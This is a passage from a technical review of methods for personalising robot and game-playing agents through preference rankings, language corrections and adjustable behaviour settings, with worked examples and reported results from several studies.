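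When a new user compares pairs of trajectories, the program freezes the planner and starts with a random embedding of 16 numbers. It adjusts these numbers until the planner reproduces the winning trajectories as well as possible, then fits a second embedding to the losing ones. To generate new behaviour, the planner uses the first embedding and moves its predictions slightly further away from those it makes with the second. The program stores the user's preferences as these 32 numbers, which it can delete or replace without changing anything else.

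Ng and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots, with 10 to 100 pairs that a program labelled by their true returns. The method improved on the unadapted planner even with 10 pairs, and 50 were generally enough. With few pairs, fine-tuning the planner itself often made it worse, even when this was done with thin matrices like those FLoRA uses to correct a reward model. Training fewer weights therefore doesn't always protect an agent's existing skills.

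Fine-tuning also became unstable with too many updates. Its results peaked after about 5,000 and fell quickly after 30,000, while the embedding's results stayed steady. This is a problem for users adjusting an agent, because they have no hidden score to show them when to stop.

Three people then each ranked 100 pairs of a simulated walker's gaits, all from policies that already walked well. One wanted the back leg to swing high with the body leaning forward, another wanted an upright body with the front knee bent, and the third wanted a gentle hop with moderately fast strides. Afterwards they compared trajectories from this method and the two best alternatives, and usually chose this method's as the closest to what they wanted. This is one of the more direct tests of adjustment by ranking, but it involved only three people, and the researchers had told them to answer consistently.

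### When style only breaks ties

Showing people only good walks has another advantage, because all their answers are then about style. An experiment with the video game Pong illustrates what can happen otherwise. Ju, Hei and colleagues (2024), in *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards*, treated each recorded game as a chess player with an Elo rating and used the rating as the game's reward. When one game beats another in a comparison, its rating changes by

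K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and K sets the size of the change. Between two games with equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5, so the winner gains K/2. The program then spreads this change evenly over the steps of the game.

They trained an agent under five ranking rules, with a program applying the rules in place of a person. Every rule put the game with the better score first, and the rules differed mainly in how they ranked two games with the same score:

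| Rule | Two games with the same score |
|---|---|
| Reward | Tie |
| Ball control | The longer game is better |
| Normal | Tie if the agent won both, otherwise the longer game is better |
| Aggressive | The shorter is better if the agent won both, the longer if it lost both |
| Sudden death | As in "normal", but a game ends once the agent is five points behind |

Only "ball control" clearly produced the intended style, with the agent keeping the ball in play for longer. Ju and colleagues call the other results unsatisfactory and leave the question of how the ranking rule relates to the final policy to later research.

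The "aggressive" rule may have failed because the behaviour it favours reverses during training. An agent that is still losing every game does better under this rule by prolonging them. Once it starts to win, the rule favours quick games, so it has to unlearn what it has just practised. "Ball control" rewards long games throughout. All five agents also started from scratch, so they had to learn basic competence as well as a style of play from the rules. A user adjusting a competent agent has an easier job if the program offers pairs of trajectories that succeed equally well.

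### Saying what to change

A person who wants the arm to move more slowly could also tell it to. If there are three things to change and each can go up or down, there are six possible instructions. Choosing one gives up to 2.6 bits of information, while comparing two trajectories gives at most one bit.

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) built a system that learns from such instructions. They collected pairs of trajectories with sentences describing how the second differed from the first, such as "move closer to the cube". They then trained two networks to turn trajectories and sentences into lists of numbers, so that adding a sentence's numbers to the first trajectory's gives roughly the second's.

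When a user watches a trajectory and types "move farther from the stove", the program computes an imaginary trajectory that follows this instruction. It then fits a reward with the Bradley–Terry formula, treating the imaginary trajectory as preferred both to the original and to the trajectories that other instructions would have produced. The second comparison assumes that people mention the most useful change first.

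Ten people tried both this language-based method and ordinary comparisons on a real arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. They gave 20 answers with each method and, after every five, rated the trajectory that the learned reward scored highest. These ratings were higher overall with language. In a survey afterwards, people also rated language 23.9% higher on average across qualities such as how quickly the robot adapted. Each answer took 11.3% less time with language, even though people had to type, partly because they watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine people found language time-efficient and one found comparisons so, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight, against six for language).

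The comparisons were at a disadvantage because the program picked pairs at random instead of informative ones. The language system had also learned beforehand about speed, distance to the pan and success at the task, which people were likely to mention. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it can interpret feedback only about objects in its training data.

Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey (2024) also regard choosing between behaviours as an indirect way to personalise a robot. A person who prefers gentle braking at traffic lights may want a defensive driving style, but the car has to infer this from the choice. Their method instead learns a continuous space of styles from demonstrations and lets people indicate the style they want.

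Ranking seems most useful when people recognise what they like but can't describe it, or when the system couldn't interpret their description. The three people who ranked walking gaits could describe what they wanted, but a language system would still have to map a phrase like "gentle hop" to the movements of that particular body.

### Adding safety without losing performance

Rankings can also teach an agent to be more careful. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that performs well but takes too many risks. It uses 100 safe recordings and 20 unsafe ones to adjust the policy directly, without a reward model or new trial runs.

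Direct preference optimisation needs two actions in the same state, and recordings rarely contain the same state twice. For each state in a safe recording, PREFINE therefore takes the recorded action as the better one, a⁺, and draws the worse one, a⁻, from the current policy. For unsafe recordings, it does the opposite. The loss for a step from a safe recording is

−ln σ(βΔ) − λ ln π(a⁺), with Δ = ln(π(a⁺) / π₀(a⁺)) − ln(π(a⁻) / π₀(a⁻))

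where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), π is the policy in training and π₀ the original one. At the start the two are identical, so Δ is 0 and the first term is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe action and halves that of the other, Δ becomes 1.39 and, with β = 1, the first term falls to 0.22. The second term makes the policy imitate the safe recordings. Without it, performance dropped sharply early in training.

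Some of these labels are wrong, since the policy's own action may be safer than the recorded one. PREFINE still greatly reduced the cost, a measure of unsafe behaviour, on all 12 simulated tasks. The table shows four of them, with the cost scaled so that the limit is 1.

| Task | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged runner | 0.93 | 0.93 | 8.04 | 0.13 |
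| Two-legged walker | 0.93 | 0.75 | 9.81 | 0.03 |
| Ball running | 0.95 | 0.41 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Car driving in a circle | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.58 | 1.23 |

The original reward fell on 11 of the 12 tasks, from 0.87 to 0.65 on average, although Verma and colleagues say that the method maintains it. Some loss is expected if part of the reward came from taking risks. For example, a runner with a speed limit can't cover as much ground. Training took about an hour and a half, compared with 10 hours or more for two alternatives, but that is still too long for someone waiting to see the effect of an answer.

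### What if a user ranks unsafe behaviour highly?

In these experiments, a program sorted the recordings into safe and unsafe using a known limit on the cost, but the limit doesn't appear in the loss. If a user preferred the reckless recordings, the same algorithm would make the policy more reckless. Similarly, Yang and colleagues asked their participants to keep the arm away from the pan, but this instruction didn't restrict the arm itself.

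A safety penalty in the original reward offers only limited protection. Suppose the reward subtracts 5 for passing over the pan, and a correction learned from a user's rankings adds 8 for the short route across it. The short route then gains a net 3. Freezing the original reward model, as FLoRA does, preserves the penalty but doesn't stop the correction from outweighing it.

To hold a limit fixed, the designer has to keep it separate from the user's preferences. A standard formulation is

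maximise the expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ limit

where the return can come from rankings but the cost comes from a measurement that the user can't change. Many algorithms for this problem subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and raise the multiple for as long as the cost is over the limit. With a limit of zero crossings, such an algorithm would raise the penalty for the pan past 8, however much the user liked the short route.

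This limits the average cost, so rare accidents can still happen, and training may fail to meet the limit. CPQ, a method that Verma and colleagues compared with PREFINE, learns from the costs directly. It still exceeded the limit on two of the 12 tasks and earned very little reward on most of the 12.

The feature-weight method allows a simpler safeguard. If the program initially assigns zero probability to a negative weight on distance, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever the person ranks first. The learned reward then never increases with closeness itself, although a strong preference for speed can still bring the arm too close. Removing from the collection every handover that comes too close prevents that as well.

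For an agent that generates new movements, a separate controller can check each command and block any that would take the arm into a forbidden zone. This check works regardless of the learned reward, but somebody has to define the zone. A zone drawn around the pan won't keep the arm away from a kettle that someone later puts beside it.

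## Can rankings train an agent with adjustable settings?

Retraining an agent for each user's taste takes time and may damage what the agent can already do. A developer can instead train an agent once for a range of behaviour and give users a setting for each quality, such as speed or softness. A *preference-conditioned policy* takes these settings as part of its input. Changing one alters the behaviour but not the network, so the user can always change it back. The agent can learn from rankings what "softer" means, and rankings can also show how soft a particular person wants it to be.

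### Ranking clips by one quality at a time

People often know how they want a robot's behaviour to change even if they couldn't write a reward function for it. Someone with a two-legged household robot may want it to walk more softly at night and take smaller steps. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) call qualities such as softness and step size *attributes*. The developer ranks recorded clips separately for each attribute, for example by how softly the robot walks rather than by which clip is better. MAPL also used separate rankings, but its researchers fixed the weight of each quality in advance, whereas here each user sets how much of each attribute they want.

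RBA-Global, the first of the two methods, uses a network to score every state on each attribute. A clip's *strength* in an attribute is the sum of its states' scores. Training fits these strengths to the rankings with the Bradley–Terry formula, where they take the place of returns.

This network can measure softness but not produce it, so the method also trains a reward function that takes target strengths as an input. This stage needs no more human answers because a program makes the comparisons. The program draws three clips at random, uses the strengths of one as the target, and marks whichever of the other two is closer to that target as better. Suppose the target is 2 for step size and 1 for softness. A clip with strengths of 2 and 0 is 1 away from the target, and one with strengths of 0 and 1 is 2 away, so the program marks the first as better. If the target were 0 for both attributes,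 it would mark the second as better.

Users never see these numbers. The robot shows a trajectory, the user asks for more or less of an attribute, and the program changes the target by binary search. If softness runs from 0 to 16 and the robot starts at 8, "more" raises the target to 12, and a "less" after that lowers it to 10. Each answer halves the remaining range, so four answers narrow it to a sixteenth of its original size.

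The second method, RBA-Local, does not use target strengths. Its reward function takes the current trajectory, an attribute and a direction, and gives higher rewards to trajectories that change that attribute slightly but noticeably and everything else as little as possible. Developers can add attributes without enlarging the input. However, reaching a distant target takes many small changes, and developers have to find training pairs that differ by the right amount, which is fairly subjective.

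Guan and colleagues tested both methods on four simulated tasks, with 20 target behaviours for each. A trial succeeded if the measured strength of each attribute was within roughly a tenth to a fifth of that attribute's range from the target. The table gives the average number of answers in successful trials and the share of trials that succeeded. The ranges cover two versions of each method, one that identifies attributes by number and one that uses a written description.

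| Task | RBA-Global | RBA-Local | Ordinary comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes in a car | 3–4 answers, 95–100% | 6–7 answers, 70–90% | 162 answers, 100% |
| Lifting with an arm | About 3 answers, 100% | 11–12 answers, 70–80% | 160 answers, 60% |
| Moving like a snake | 4–6 answers, 80–85% | 4–6 answers, 55–60% | 5% succeeded |
| Walking | About 4 answers, 95–100% | About 5 answers, 90–95% | 85 answers, 100% |

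Users answer far fewer questions, but the developer has to label and order clips beforehand. RBA-Global needed about 200 labelled clips, and the orderings among them, to learn two attributes. Fully ordering 200 clips by hand takes at least about 1,250 comparisons per attribute, or 2,500 for both. Each user in the lane-changing task saves about 158 answers, so it would take about 16 users to save as many answers as the developer made comparisons. A partial ordering might be enough, and if a program can measure the attribute, ordering the clips takes almost no human effort. The test judged success by measured attribute strengths, so it doesn't show whether people would have been satisfied.

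Both methods failed more often near the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. In one walking trial, RBA-Global raised its target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the steps got no longer and the binary search got stuck. The network that measured attribute strength was still accurate in this range, so the failures came mainly from the reward function. Guan and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the network learns one ordering per attribute, while the reward function has to learn a different ordering for every possible target.

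### Settings that take effect at once

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *AlignDiff* that, with this approach, the agent needs more training whenever the user's wishes change, and that a reward for single steps ignores the trajectory as a whole.

A small example supports the second criticism. Suppose a walker moves at either 0.5 or 1.5 metres per second in each of two time steps, and the target is an average of 1. One slow step and one fast step, in either order, hit the target, while two slow steps or two fast ones miss it. This is the same pattern as in the lunch box, so no reward for single steps can express it unless the state records the earlier speed. If the walker can also move at a steady 1 metre per second, a step reward can favour that speed, so this limit need not prevent a good result.

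AlignDiff therefore measures strength with a network that takes a whole trajectory as input. Crowd workers compared pairs of videos on each attribute separately, judging, for example, which robot was faster, had the longer stride or moved more like a human. The network learns from these answers through the Bradley–Terry formula and gives every trajectory a strength from 0 to 1 in each attribute. The trained network then labels a large set of recordings, and a diffusion planner learns from them to generate trajectories with given strengths.

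The planner also receives a *mask* that marks which attributes the user cares about. Without it, a speed of 0 could mean "as slow as possible" or "any speed will do". During training, the program hides attributes at random so the planner learns to handle any combination. When the robot is running, the planner generates several candidate trajectories, the strength network picks the one closest to the settings, and the robot takes the first step of that trajectory and plans again. A new setting therefore takes effect without further training. In one test, the target speed and torso height of a simulated walker changed every 200 steps, and the walker followed both closely.

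To test whether people could see the effect of a setting, Dong and colleagues set one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, shuffled the three resulting videos and asked people to sort them. They collected 2,160 questionnaires from 424 people. With AlignDiff trained on human comparisons, people sorted the videos correctly 95% of the time for a one-legged hopper, 94% for the walker and 66% for a humanoid. For an agent trained on attribute rewards, which Dong and colleagues describe as an improved version of RBA, the figures were 16%, 59% and 0%.

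If only a completely correct order counted, guessing would be right 17% of the time. Scores of 0% suggest that many people saw the same few videos. If so, the results depend on fewer independent tests than there were questionnaires, though the difference is still large. AlignDiff also scored higher than the other methods on how closely its trajectories matched the target strengths, but the same network selected the trajectories and measured the match.

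Human comparisons produced clearer settings than a program's comparisons did. People sorted 85% of AlignDiff's videos correctly when it had learned from human comparisons, and 74% when a program had made the comparisons using formulas. A formula for speed is exact, but human comparisons may have taught the network which differences people notice. On the hopper, AlignDiff matched the target about as well with 2,000 of the program's comparisons as with 10,000, but clearly worse with 500. AlignDiff's main drawback is that it generates each plan slowly.

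### One policy for every set of weights

A designer who can already measure each quality doesn't need rankings to define it. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2024) wrote five reward functions for a simulated robot that looks for objects in a house. The functions reward finishing quickly, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects, and staying safe, which includes avoiding collisions. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of the five, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

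At the start of each training episode, the program draws new weights at random and gives them to the policy as an input. After training in 10,000 simulated houses, one policy covers all the weights, so adapting it to a user only requires finding that user's five weights. Someone with a sleeping child might want most of the weight on safety, while someone in a hurry might want all of it on time.

Hwang and colleagues compared several ways of finding the weights:

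- From a *demonstration*, the program finds the weights under which the policy would most probably have taken the same actions.
- From *pairwise comparisons*, it fits the weights with the Bradley–Terry formula.
- In a *group comparison*, the user compares two sets of trajectories, each generated with one set of weights, and every answer rules out part of the possible weights.
- From a *written instruction*, ChatGPT proposes the weights.

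The table shows how similar the results were to weights chosen by experts, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives the share of cases in which five people, after reading a scenario, picked the trajectory meant for it over one meant for a different scenario. Guessing would give 50%.

| Source of the weights | Answers | Trajectories watched | Similarity to experts' weights | Intended trajectory chosen |
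|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | – | – | 0.71 | 56% |
| Pairwise comparisons | 50 | 100 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Pairwise comparisons | 500 | 1,000 | 0.90 | Not tested |
| Comparisons of groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Comparisons of groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.86 | 59% |
| Written instruction | – | – | 0.61 | 60% |

Group comparisons did best, although they reduce the user's effort by less than they reduce the number of answers. In three of the rows, the user watches 100 trajectories. Groups seem to show more clearly what a set of weights does, since one trajectory may look careful by chance. The two kinds of comparison also used different fitting procedures, which may explain part of the gap.

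The result for 50 pairwise comparisons is surprisingly poor. Five equal weights have a similarity of at least 0.45 to any possible set of weights, so the robot would have matched the experts better by using equal weights and ignoring the user's answers. The differences in the last column are uncertain because only five people judged, and even the best method was only 15 percentage points better than guessing.

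The settings also affected how often the robot found the object, although Hwang and colleagues treat success as something every user expects. With equal weights, the robot succeeded in 60% of 100 episodes. Success rose to 68% when exploring the house had four times the weight of each other objective, and fell to 50% when safety did. The safety setting also shortened the average episode from 86 steps to 52, so the robot may have avoided collisions partly by giving up sooner, which a user who asks for more care would probably not expect.

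### Starting from an instruction

Written instructions take little effort to give but leave unclear exactly how much each goal matters, which comparisons can then settle. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025), which is unrelated to MAPL, combines the two for a route planner. The planner scores each route by a weighted sum of ten qualities, such as safety, speed and scenery. A language model reads the user's instruction and proposes several sets of weights. The closer a set of weights is to these proposals, the higher its starting probability. The program then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule as the user compares routes.

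In the earlier handover example, the program started with three equally likely tastes, and one ranking raised "distance only" to 72%. If the person had first said "keep away from me", a language model might have assigned probabilities of 10% to "speed only", 70% to "distance only" and 20% to "both equally". The same ranking would then have raised "distance only" to about 90%. Without the instruction, reaching that level took two rankings.

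After five comparisons, a version without language predicted 79% of new choices between routes correctly, and versions with five different language models predicted 85% to 88%. The gap narrowed with more comparisons. A household task tested how far the robot's behaviour fell short of behaviour planned from the user's true preferences. With four of the five models, this shortfall was smaller than with comparisons alone, but with GPT-4o-mini it was almost three times as large, because that model badly misread some instructions and five comparisons weren't enough to correct the mistakes.

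Users of MAPLE can also mark a question as too hard to answer. A language model uses this feedback to predict which of the most informative questions the user could answer. This raised the share of answerable questions in the route task from 43% to 58%. These figures all come from simulated users, and Mahmud and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

No fixed list of qualities will contain everything a user might mention. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which learns a user's reward from typed corrections. Five people with little or no experience with robots used it to steer a simulated robot towards preferences chosen in advance, such as keeping away from electronics while carrying coffee. FLEX learned the intended reward and kept performing well, while other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant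 features.

### Adjusting a robot while it works

People can also adjust the settings themselves. In a 2024 study, 23 people changed the style of a painting while a robot traced a shape on its own. They used ACORD, an algorithm that lets people change features of a robot's behaviour in real time. The study compared ACORD with an ordinary trained policy and with *shared autonomy*, in which the person and the program steer together. People liked the control and expression they had with ACORD, which were comparable to those of shared autonomy, even though the robot could trace the shape by itself.

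ACORD trains the robot to behave in many different ways, and people use its controls to select among these behaviors. The controls do not come from rankings. The study is good evidence that people can use such controls during a task, but not that a robot can learn from rankings what the controls should mean.

### Does the behaviour follow the setting?

An agent can accept a setting as input and still ignore it or respond in the wrong direction. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual scores can fail to reflect these problems.

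One of these scores, the *hypervolume*, looks at all the results an agent produced and measures how much of the space of possible results they match or beat. With two objectives, it is the area covered by rectangles that run from a fixed reference point to each result. Another, the *expected utility*, takes many different sets of weights w, finds the agent's result v with the highest weighted sum w · v for each, and averages these sums:

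expected utility = average over w of the highest value of w · v among all the agent's results v

It uses the best result the agent produced under *any* setting, which may not be the one that the user gets after choosing w.

Suppose a walker has a setting for the weight on speed, with the rest on steadiness. The table gives the speed and steadiness scores, in that order, for three agents. One follows the setting, another produces the same four gaits in a jumbled order, and the third always walks the same way.

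| Weight on speed | Follows the setting | Jumbled | No setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2, 10 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 |
| 0.4 | 5, 9 | 2, 10 | 7, 7 |
| 0.6 | 9, 5 | 10, 2 | 7, 7 |
| 0.9 | 10, 2 | 5, 9 | 7, 7 |
| Hypervolume (from 0, 0) | 69 | 69 | 49 |
| Expected utility | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| Average value the user gets | 8.3 | 6.1 | 7.0 |

Both standard scores are as high for the jumbled agent as for the one that follows the setting, and well above those for the agent with no setting. Yet the jumbled agent's users would be better off without the setting. For example, a user who gives speed a weight of 0.9 gets a gait worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.4, although the agent can produce one worth 9.2.

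de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose checking the order directly, with Spearman's rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the return on that objective. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of settings tested and d is the difference between a setting's rank by weight and its rank by return. A value of 1 means that more weight always brings a higher return, and −1 means the reverse. The jumbled agent's speeds rank third, first, fourth and second, so Σd² = 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10 and ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. The agent that follows the setting has a ρ of 1.

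The agents were trained on three video games, each with three objectives, and tested with 30 sets of weights on the objectives. The table compares an ordinary agent with no settings to one that takes the weights as an input.

| Game | Expected utility, no settings | Expected utility, with settings | Rank correlation for each objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 5.68 | 5.82 | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |
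| Snake | 1.99 | 1.97 | 0.96, −0.16, −0.66 |
| Online battle game | 2.31 | 1.69 | 0.74, 0.52, 0.06 |

In two of the games, the agent without adjustable settings had both higher expected utility and higher hypervolume. The rank correlations show which settings worked. All three worked in Tetris, and when the weights switched mid-game from dropping pieces and completing combinations to rotating pieces, the agent soon rotated pieces much more often. In Snake, giving more weight to one objective tended to lower that objective's return, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a badly designed reward is the cause. In the battle game, the weight on towers made almost no difference.

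An agent that does everything badly but in the right order gets a perfect score on this measure, so the measure can only supplement the usual scores. A low correlation can also be harmless, for instance when the agent does almost as well as possible on an objective whatever its weight. The measure checks the order using the designer's reward functions, which may not match what users mean by "safe" or "soft". Asking people to sort videos, as AlignDiff's evaluators did, tests whether they can see the intended difference. A developer could use both tests before release and leave out any setting that fails either one.
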